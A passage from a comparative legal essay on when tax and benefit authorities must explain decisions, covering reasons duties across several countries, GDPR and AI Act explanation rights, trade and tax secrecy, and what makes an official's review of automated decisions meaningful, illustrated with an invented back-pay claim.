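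Australia has no general common-law duty to give reasons either, and its statutes leave a larger gap for tax. Thomas, Payne and colleagues set out the rules as of 2021 in *When is the Commissioner of Taxation required to give a taxpayer reasons?*, published by the Australian tax ombudsman. The Taxation Administration Act requires the Commissioner to give reasons automatically for a short list of decisions, such as imposing a penalty or declining to give a private ruling, but none of these decisions concerns how much tax a person owes. The statute on judicial review lets people request reasons for many federal decisions but excludes those that make or lead up to a tax assessment. The statute on the administrative appeals tribunal also gave a general right to request reasons, but Parliament excluded decisions on tax objections.

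The Commissioner still had to give reasons once a taxpayer applied to the tribunal, and had 28 days to file a statement of them. A taxpayer who appealed directly to the Federal Court would receive the Commissioner's contentions but no statement of reasons as such. The Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced the tribunal that the article describes.

Taxpayers are at a disadvantage because they may have to object to an amended assessment before they know the reasons for it. They must state their grounds of objection fully and in detail, and can add to them later only with permission, while the Commissioner can defend the assessment on new grounds. If an amended Australian tax assessment had put the 400 of back pay in the wrong year, the taxpayer might have received only a new total and would have had to guess which ground to plead. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some people start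 proceedings to discover the reasons and then drop the case. They add that the tax office usually gives reasons, in line with its published charter, but taxpayers cannot compel it to do so.

### Benefits and tax in the United States

In the United States, the duty to explain benefit cuts comes from the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare payments are a kind of property for people who meet the legal conditions, so a state cannot stop them without due process of law. Before stopping payments, the state must send timely notice detailing its reasons and offer a hearing. The Court reasoned that a person who qualifies for welfare but loses it while the dispute is pending may have nothing to live on and little chance of arguing the case well.

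*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited the right to a hearing before benefits stop. The Court held that the government could stop disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need, before holding a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest in the payment, the risk of a mistake together with the likely value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. It ruled this way partly because the agency had already told Eldridge why it thought his disability had ended and had let him reply in writing.

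Courts have disagreed about how much of the calculation a benefit notice must show. In *Dilda v. Quern* (1980), a federal appeals court required Illinois to give recipients a breakdown of the income and deductions behind a reduced award, because recipients could not otherwise find mistakes. Other appeals courts have accepted less detail when a change in the law reduced many awards at once. More recent cases concern Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, where states have used software to set the amount of care.

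The *Mathews* factors favour a specific notice in the back-pay claim. The claimant stands to lose 200 out of 600, the payroll feed makes a predictable kind of mistake, and a line identifying the payment and its source would cost very little once the agency had programmed it. Advance notice would also let the claimant produce a payslip before the money stopped.

When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) determines that a person owes more tax, it sends a formal letter called a notice of deficiency. Section 7522 of the Internal Revenue Code requires the notice to describe the basis of the tax due and identify the amounts, but an inadequate description does not make the notice invalid. In *QinetiQ US Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), the notice stated only that the company had not shown it was entitled to a deduction. The company argued that the IRS had violated the general requirement of reasoned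 decisions in administrative law. The federal appeals court rejected the argument because Congress had created a separate system of review for tax.

Tax Court review is the best argument for leaving the IRS with only a minimal duty to give reasons. Taxpayers can go to the court before paying, and it hears the evidence itself and decides the correct amount, so a poor explanation from the IRS does not bind it. Taxpayers also usually hold the relevant records, and they supplied most of the figures. If courts struck down notices for weak reasons, some people who did owe the tax would escape it because the time limit for a new notice had passed. Writing fuller reasons for every notice would also burden an agency that deals with a very large number of returns.

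This argument works well for a company with lawyers and a disputed deduction, but less well for someone who cannot tell from a notice what the IRS thinks is wrong and has 90 days to decide whether to petition a court. The Earned Income Tax Credit, for example, functions as a benefit because low-paid workers can receive it as a cash refund, but they claim it on their tax returns, and disputes about it follow tax procedure. A worker who loses the credit may need an explanation as urgently as someone who loses welfare.

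### How specific the reasons must be

Two judgments from 2025 show what a court expects once a tax office has a duty to give reasons. In the first, *BCJ v Commissioner for the South African Revenue Service*, Slingers (2025) ruled on a taxpayer's request for reasons about a set of transactions that included a promissory note for 157 million rand. The revenue service had applied a general rule against tax avoidance, which has one set of tests for arrangements made in the context of business and another for those made outside it. The service used the business tests and concluded that the arrangement lacked commercial substance. The taxpayer asked why the service thought the arrangement had a business context at all.

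In reply, the service again explained why the arrangement lacked commercial substance. It argued that the taxpayer already knew enough to object, and twice encouraged him to withdraw his application. Slingers disagreed. Adequate reasons must refer to the relevant facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, without leaving the taxpayer to guess at any of them. The taxpayer could understand why the service thought there was an arrangement, a tax benefit and a lack of substance, but not why it found a business context. He therefore could not object to that finding, which determined which test applied. An explanation was more necessary because the statute did not define the term.

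The service also pointed to the taxpayer's own letter, which had mentioned commercial consequences. The judge replied that the service had not necessarily based its finding on this. A year and a half after the assessment, the court ordered the service to give a proper answer within ten days. It did not decide the avoidance dispute.

The timing of the request mattered because South African rules let a taxpayer ask for reasons before lodging an objection, which must itself contain detailed grounds. A German taxpayer could not bring such an application because, as the German contributors to Zußner and Wang's study explain, German courts reject a demand for reasons unless the person also challenges the decision. Slingers took part of the definition of adequate reasons from an Australian judgment, which requires enough detail for people to tell whether there is an error of fact or law worth challenging.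 But an Australian taxpayer with an amended assessment generally has no right to reasons that meet this standard before objecting.

The second judgment concerned a company that wanted the Canada Revenue Agency to accept tax returns filed after the three-year limit for refunds. An earlier court ruling had allowed late filing under a different refund provision. The agency refused the request, saying that the ruling was distinguishable without explaining how, and that Parliament had "made it clear" that no extension was possible. Stratas (2025), in *Jennings-Clyde, Inc. v. Attorney General of Canada*, found nothing in the statutory wording that made this clear and no analysis of context or purpose that might have supported the claim. As far as the record showed, the agency had also raised the earlier ruling itself, without asking the company about it. The Federal Court of Appeal sent the case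 back for a new decision with adequate reasons.

Stratas was sympathetic about the agency's workload. He accepted short reasons, as long as a reader can easily see how the points on the page connect, and references to precise passages in other documents. An official can write good reasons for a recurring issue once and paste them into later letters. Officials may also refer to internal memos and guidance, but only if the public can read them.

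Both disputes involved large sums, and the South African judge gave the reasons extra weight because the authority has limited freedom to change its grounds later in avoidance cases. Either court might demand less of a routine notice. The Canadian case was also about discretionary relief, which the court itself could not grant. An appeal against an ordinary Canadian income tax assessment goes to the Tax Court, which can decide whether the amount is right.

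Even so, the back-pay claim has the same gap that Slingers identified. A letter could explain the deduction of half a unit for each unit of earnings, and show that half of 400 is 200, without mentioning the earlier decision to treat back pay as earnings for this month. The programmers made that decision when they wrote the software, perhaps without seeing it as a legal choice. An official can explain it without understanding any code, provided that somebody has recorded the decision and the rule behind it. Under Stratas's standard, the official could not simply refer to an internal software specification that the claimant cannot read.

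### Why tax and benefits differ

One justification for giving taxpayers fewer reasons is that they supplied the data themselves. Someone who reports an income of 30,000 and is assessed on 30,000 does not need to be told where the figure came from. This justification fails when the authority replaces the person's figure with its own, and it is weakening as tax offices fill in returns with data from employers and banks. Thomas and colleagues find it odd that an Australian taxpayer has no right to reasons for an amended assessment when returns rely increasingly on pre-filled information. The payroll feed in the back-pay claim also weakens the justification, because the claimant did not supply the 400 and may not recognise it.

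The volume of assessments is a weaker reason to treat tax and benefits differently, because benefit agencies also issue notices in enormous numbers. Volume does affect how an authority can reasonably give reasons. The German pension court accepted standard text and abbreviated arithmetic, and the Canadian court accepted reusable paragraphs. Software that calculates an award already has the inputs for that case, so printing them takes little extra work. Explaining an unusual classification takes more, but fewer notices need it.

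Full appeals are a better reason for treating tax differently, since a tribunal that decides the amount afresh can correct a mistake the authority never explained. But British benefit claimants also have full appeals, and they still have a right to written reasons. A right of appeal also doesn't help people who cannot see that they have grounds to use it. They are most likely to be people with small sums at stake and no adviser, for whom it makes little sense to start a case just to learn the reasons.

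The clearest difference between tax and benefit cases is the effect of waiting. The claimant in the invented case loses a third of this month's benefit, and a successful appeal half a year later will come too late for this month's rent. Many taxpayers can dispute a bill before paying it, or can at least pay the disputed amount from savings. But some tax offices collect disputed debts before the dispute is settled, and an audit can delay a refund that a low-paid worker was counting on. Such hardship is an argument for early, specific reasons from either office, and the argument is strongest when the figure came from a source the person has never seen.

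## What explanation a person can demand under data protection and AI law

People in the European Union have two further rights to an explanation, which they can use against public authorities as well as companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, provides one for automated decisions that use personal data. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, provides another for decisions that rely on certain AI systems, even if an official makes them.

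### Information about the logic involved

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them and for any available information on where it got data they did not supply. This applies however the organisation makes its decisions. If it uses automated decision-making, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to be told so and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the decision-making for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this information about automated decision-making without waiting for a request.

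Article 15(1)(h) refers to decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A reduction in a benefit award made by software without an official's involvement is one example. An official's decision that takes a score into account usually falls outside Article 22, although the EU's highest court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. British claimants must use the UK's separate version of the GDPR.

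### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after a credit assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

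The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the firm in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but it decided that the firm had done enough, even though the firm had sent her nothing new. She challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the firm's account. The court had good reason to doubt that account, because the score CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the firm's assessment had found that she could not be trusted to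 pay 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what counts as "meaningful" information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court compared the language versions of the GDPR. The term suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish, while in English and German it can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

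The Court based the rest of its answer on the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The organisation must make clear which of the person's data it used, however complex the processing was. The Court added that the Vienna judges might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

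Article 22(3) covers automated decisions based on a contract or on consent. Authorities usually rely instead on a statute that permits automation, and the GDPR leaves suitable safeguards to that statute. But Article 15(1)(h) does not distinguish between these grounds, so the right to an explanation should also apply to automated decisions by a benefit agency.

An official with no training in computing could meet the Court's standard with a list of the data used and a way to rerun the case with other values. But a simple explanation is harder to check than a formula. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was simple and apparently untrue. The Court dealt with this by requiring the firm to explain how the actual assessment had reached its result, and why that result differed from the one it had given CK. It did not give people a general right to enough information to test the explanation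 themselves. An organisation can also still choose the true counterfactual that is least awkward for it.

### What the back-pay claimant would learn

Suppose the claimant in the invented case lives in an EU country, and that the month in question is March. An explanation that met the Court's standard might read:

> We calculated your award for March automatically. The full monthly amount is 600. Your employer's payroll return showed earnings of 400 for March, and we deducted half of those earnings, which left an award of 400. If the return had shown earnings of 200, your award would have been 500, and if it had shown no earnings, your award would have been 600.

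This explanation identifies the data and their source, describes the procedure and shows what difference other data would have made. The copy of the data might be even more useful, because the payroll record could show that the employer had labelled the payment as arrears.

The explanation leaves out much of what administrative law requires. It does not cite the provision behind the deduction or give any legal ground for counting back pay as earnings in the month the employer paid it. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that may not help here, because the employer did pay 400 in March. The mistake is in how the authority classified the payment.

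Article 15(1)(h) would probably not cover the risk score of 0.81, because the score only led an official to check the claim. It probably would if the software had automatically suspended the payment when the score passed 0.75. The authority might then explain that the software would not have suspended the payment if the claimant had not moved. The Court requires an account of what the organisation actually did, so the official should rerun the model without the move before saying this. Subtracting the move's share from the score is not enough, because the effects of the move and the change in income on the score may overlap.

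### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the AI system. It applies to decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act (*Article 86*, AI Act Service Desk, European Commission). The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" mean that people do not have to prove this harm before asking.

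The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not define these terms. An explanation of the role would have to cover at least what the system produced and what the official did with it. It is less clear what the "main elements" are. If they include the facts and grounds the official relied on, Article 86 comes close to a duty to give reasons. BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC represents consumer organisations and campaigned for the right, but recital 171 supports BEUC's reading because it describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights.

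The same recital could help an authority refuse an explanation, because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. The authority might argue that an official who weighed a score against other evidence did not rely mainly on the score. The claimant has the stronger argument, because Article 86 does not contain the word "mainly" and recitals, which help to interpret EU legislation, cannot override its articles.

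Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. That is a fair assessment for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 adds more when an official decides after seeing an algorithm's output. Such decisions are common in benefit agencies and usually fall outside Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

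The two rights apply to different parts of the back-pay claim. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the calculator that reduced the award from 600 to 400 is probably not an AI system, but the GDPR covers its calculation. A machine learning model that produced the risk score would be an AI system, but the claimant would still need a decision with a significant effect. Holding back the payment during the check might qualify, but a check the claimant never noticed would not.

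### Which tax and benefit systems are high-risk

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this point to unemployment, family, housing and other benefits. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft. The table combines the Act's rules with the Commission's examples.

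| Use of the AI system | Classification |
|---|---|
| Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit, and how much | High-risk, point 5(a) |
| Flagging benefit applications for possible fraud, with an official investigating | High-risk, point 5(a) |
| Answering an official's legal questions about a particular claim for care benefits | High-risk, point 5(a) |
| Summarising medical reports that the official must also review | Exempt as a narrow task |
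| Deciding on tax remission | Outside point 5(a) |
| Checking tax compliance for non-punitive purposes | Outside point 6 |
| Profiling people in a criminal tax investigation | High-risk, point 6(e) |

An authority cannot avoid the classification by adding an official. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they use people's data to evaluate personal aspects of them. Scoring individual claimants for fraud risk is profiling, so a model that does this is not exempt.

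The main dispute is over fraud detection. The Act's only express exception for it is in point 5(b), on credit scoring, and covers systems used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(a) has no such exception. An authority could still cite the draft guidelines' section on health and life insurance, where the European Commission reads recital 58 to mean that fraud detection systems "should not be classified as high-risk in general". If that reading were correct, many benefit fraud models would not be classified as high-risk.

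However, Recital 58 refers more narrowly to systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services, and a national benefit agency does not offer financial services of that kind. The Commission's draft guidelines also give the flagging of benefit applications as an example of a high-risk system, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Both the text of the Act and this example therefore count against extending the exception to benefits, although clearer final guidelines would help.

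Tax offices receive much lighter treatment. Point 6 covers law enforcement, and recital 59 excludes systems used for administrative tax proceedings. A tax office with powers of criminal investigation comes within point 6 only when it uses a listed system for that work. A country cannot decide whether point 6 applies just by calling an offence administrative, because the EU's courts can examine whether the offence is criminal in substance. But a taxpayer generally has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of an ordinary assessment, even if a machine learning model led the office to reject a deduction.

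This distinction works poorly for family support. Point 5(a) covers a parent who receives a family benefit but may not cover one who receives similar help through a tax reduction, since the Commission does not regard tax remission as a benefit. Benefits paid by a tax office should still count, because point 5(a) covers any public authority. A tax credit that the office pays out in cash could be classed as either a benefit or a tax reduction.

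### When the AI rules apply

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

The amendment's effect on Article 86, the right to an explanation, is uncertain. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, says the right applies from 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so that date stands. But it did postpone Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. An authority could therefore argue that until December 2027 no benefit system is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right.

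The Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the new starting date only if its design later changes significantly, but authorities must bring all their systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. On this wording, an agency that introduced a risk model in 2026 and did not significantly change its design might owe no explanation under Article 86 until then.

The amendment also weakened organisations' duty to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI systems. They now need only take measures to support its development, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency could comply by providing a training course, even if the officials who took it still could not explain a score.

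The amendment left the GDPR right of access unchanged, but it allows organisations, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. A benefit agency could use this provision to test whether changes of address act as a proxy for ethnicity in its risk model.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR. The draft would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might use this against a claimant who wants evidence for an appeal. The claimant could reply that in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court described contesting the decision as a main purpose of the right to an explanation.

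### Trade secrets and tax secrecy

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that sells scoring software to an authority may well meet this definition. An authority that built its own fraud model would find this harder, because it does not compete with anyone.

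In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an organisation claiming trade secrecy, as Dun & Bradstreet did, must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access if a trade secret would be revealed, because the legislature cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance.

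Tax secrecy protects the confidentiality of other taxpayers' affairs, and the procedure just described works well for that purpose. It also protects the methods a tax office uses to select returns for checking. Section 88 of the German Fiscal Code, for example, forbids publishing details of the tax authorities' risk management systems if this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation.

Article 23 of the GDPR allows legislatures to restrict the right of access in order to protect taxation or social security. A restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of the right. The statute must define the restriction's scope and provide safeguards against abuse. A tax office therefore needs a legal basis for withholding an explanation and cannot simply declare its model confidential. National law can also restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI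 Act, provided that the restriction complies with EU law.

The case for secrecy is strongest for thresholds. Suppose a tax office checks every return with travel deductions above 3,000. If it published that figure, people could safely invent deductions of 2,900. The office can check only a small share of returns, so it depends on people not knowing which ones it will choose.

This argument does not justify withholding the data used in a decision. Telling the back-pay claimant that the payroll return showed 400 gives nobody a way to cheat. The argument is also weak for features that people cannot easily change, such as age. Even for a sensitive model, an authority can often give a useful counterfactual without disclosing a weight or threshold. It could tell a claimant that the software would not have suspended the payment without the move, and not disclose the figures 0.15 and 0.75. If many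 claimants compared such answers, they could eventually work out part of the model, but that takes more effort than reading a published formula.

Secrecy also helps hide an authority's mistakes, and CK's case suggests how hard they can be to uncover. She had a final court ruling in her favour in 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice had explained how to interpret the GDPR, but the case still had to go back to the Vienna court. Few benefit claimants could keep up a dispute for that long. They can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information it needs from the organisation, but CK's case began with such a complaint too.

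## What makes an official's review count as meaningful

Under the GDPR, a person usually has a right to learn the logic behind a decision only if no official took a real part in it. Article 22 allows the solely automated decisions it covers only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An official's signature can take a decision outside Article 22, so authorities have a motive to add one even if the official does little.

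The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than "just a token gesture" and to come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision", as quoted in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

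### When the score is the decision

A German consumer was refused credit because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. He asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase his data. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment. It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to make, perform or end a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused almost everyone whose score was too low. If SCHUFA had won, the consumer might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA had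 not refused the loan.

Suppose a benefit agency buys scores from a company and refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score badly. An official signs each refusal, but under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the company may already have made the decision. The judgment is less useful against an agency that calculates its own scores, because it dealt with a score that one organisation supplied to another. An applicant there can argue instead that officials who adopt nearly every score are making only a token gesture. In the invented back-pay claim, nobody drew strongly on the risk score, because it led only to a check.

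### The British rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom now permits most automated decisions, with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B keeps tighter conditions for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health. These conditions would affect many disability benefits but not the back-pay claim. Article 22C requires the authority to inform people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and have a human look at it if they ask.

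A nominal review used to help a British authority avoid a prohibition. For most decisions it now helps the authority avoid only the safeguards, so there is less incentive to pretend. Shoosmiths expects authorities to have less reason to involve a person before the decision, though they will still need people to review it afterwards. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and its own departments run some of the largest automated systems.

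The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, listed the final version for winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, and its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The March text is therefore the regulator's provisional view.

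In its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO takes the view that software does not make a decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as a business's rule that it accepts only certain payment cards. A benefits department could argue that its calculator does the same when it deducts half of a claimant's earnings. If that argument succeeded, the back-pay claimant could not use Article 22C.

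The claimant has a good reply. The ICO also lists determining a tax liability and refusing a benefit as decisions with legal effects, and it does not count designing a system as human involvement in later decisions. The programmers chose how to treat back pay long before this employer paid this claimant 400, and nobody has since considered whether the result is right. If the reply succeeded, Article 22C would give the claimant a way to reach a human. British benefit law does not provide one directly, because a change driven by the payroll feed is not an appealable decision.

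### Five requirements, tested on the back-pay claim

The ICO's draft requires the reviewer to review the decision early enough to affect it, have the power to change it, understand the system and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer also needs enough time to do this. A reviewer can meet all but one of these conditions. In each variant below, an official has to approve the software's cut from 600 to 400, which is based on the misclassified back pay.

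An official who sees only the new amount may have full power to change it, but she has nothing to compare it with and can only judge whether 400 looks odd. If the screen also shows earnings of 400 and the formula, she can redo the calculation, but the calculation is correct. To find the mistake, she needs the payslip or the employer's label for the payment. For reviews that a person requests after a decision, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) asks organisations to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and to have the reviewer consider any new evidence from the person. An agency could read "original facts" narrowly and supply only the payroll figure, which would defeat the purpose because the claimant disputes that figure.

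Meeting the legal standard for meaningful review does not guarantee that an official could have found the error. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, which sets a low bar for how much information a reviewer needs. A manager who looks only at the clocking-in data could not tell if the clock was ten minutes fast. On the same approach, an official who confirmed that the payroll feed showed 400 might be meaningfully involved in a decision that was still wrong.

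Suppose the official has the payslip but only two minutes to review each claim. Within thirty seconds, she notices a line that reads "arrears, January and February". She then has to look up the rule on back pay, perhaps ring the employer, and record why she is changing the amount. If that takes twelve minutes, she has used up the time for six claims. Neither Article 22 nor the ICO's criteria set a minimum time, but an official who cannot read the relevant data in the time available cannot take it into account, so a tight limit is evidence that the review was nominal. Two minutes may be enough when the payslip and the feed agree and nothing looks unusual. An average of two minutes is therefore acceptable, but not a hard limit, because officials must be able to spend much longer on the claims that need it.

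In another variant, the official has the payslip and the time, but needs a manager's consent to depart from the software's amount. Authorities often require a second signature for large payments, and if the manager reads the file and makes a real choice, a human has still decided. The arrangement is more troubling when only departures need consent. Approving 400 then takes one click, while restoring 600 takes a form, a wait and possibly an awkward conversation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the ICO's warning that reviewers must feel confident they will not be penalised for overriding a system. An authority could check whether its consent rule is harmless by counting how often officials ask for consent and how often managers give it. If nobody ever asks, officials probably have no real power to change the result.

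Officials without training in computing worry most about the competence requirement. Under the ICO's draft, reviewers should be trained to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The draft's list for reviews after a decision is almost identical but omits "logic" without explanation. An official needs little knowledge to review a fixed-rule calculator: that the software takes earnings from the payroll feed, assigns them to the month of payment and cannot distinguish wages from arrears. An authority could put this on one page. A new colleague who has read that page is better able to review this claim than an expert in benefit law who assumes that somebody has already checked the payroll figures.

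Reviewing a statistical model's score requires more of the official. She should know what the score estimates, what information the model lacks and how often a high score is a false alarm. She doesn't need to follow the mathematics, but somebody in the authority has to measure how often false alarms occur and tell her.

Finally, an official may have all of this and still click "approve" without thinking. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human took part. Its 2019 post also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Suppose officials change 10 of 1,000 outputs. If the software was wrong in just those 10 cases, they caught every error, but if it was wrong in 60, they missed at least 50. To check for missed errors,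 the authority could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's outputs, then compare the results. Researchers have tested how readily officials follow a machine, but an authority needs to know about its own staff and software.

An official must also consider the case before the decision takes effect. If the agency pays 400 on the 28th and the official opens the file on the 30th, she was not involved in the decision, although her review may satisfy the separate right to human intervention under Article 22C. In the ICO's view, spot checks satisfy neither requirement. They leave some decisions unchecked, and the person affected does not initiate them.

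In September 2025, an Austrian court took a broader view of what can make human involvement meaningful. According to Shoosmiths, the factors that counted against finding the processing solely automated included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny, record keeping and the right to an independent review. The court also gave weight to advisers discussing the outcome with the person concerned. In the back-pay claim, that conversation might be the most useful safeguard, because the claimant may well know that the extra 400 was for earlier months.

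### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty to date under the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and worked with the Dutch authority on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the finding was based on the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

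Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Uber would appeal and its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension. A chance to dispute a suspension does not involve a human in the original decision, and drivers had already lost their income by the time they could use it. A benefit agency whose software suspends payments and whose officials review the suspensions later would face the same difficulty unless a law authorised the suspension.

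The fine does not establish how much a reviewer has to do, because the Dutch authority found no reviewer at all. Reviewers who are involved in name only are probably a more common problem. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely to be making solely automated recruitment decisions without realising it. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that accompanied the ICO's guidance also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. To penalise an inattentive review, a regulator would have to examine staffing, permissions and individual files, which is much harder than establishing that there was no reviewer.

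### Oversight duties under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. According to Shoosmiths' summary, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand and monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For benefit systems, these duties start in December 2027.

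These rules could help an official who now sees only a score, because the agency could demand a product that shows more. But they govern what the overseer is able to do and do not require an official to consider each claim. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for cutting a benefit. It would also not address the mistake in the back-pay claim, since the benefit calculator is probably not an AI system under the Act.

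### When an official signs: the duty to inquire

A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22C even if the software largely determined the outcome. According to Shoosmiths, the ICO looked at local authorities' use of algorithms for benefits and housing in 2023 and raised no concerns, largely because it found no decisions made without human involvement. People affected by decisions outside Article 22C have to rely on other law, which in England includes the general law on how public authorities must reach decisions.

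Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, finds a suitable rule in a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools and abandon an approved plan to replace them. The Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan. He doubted that the council could select pupils before the school year began, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so Lord Diplock concluded that he had not informed himself adequately.

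Huq argues that this duty to inquire applies when an official relies on AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How thoroughly it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the recommendation.

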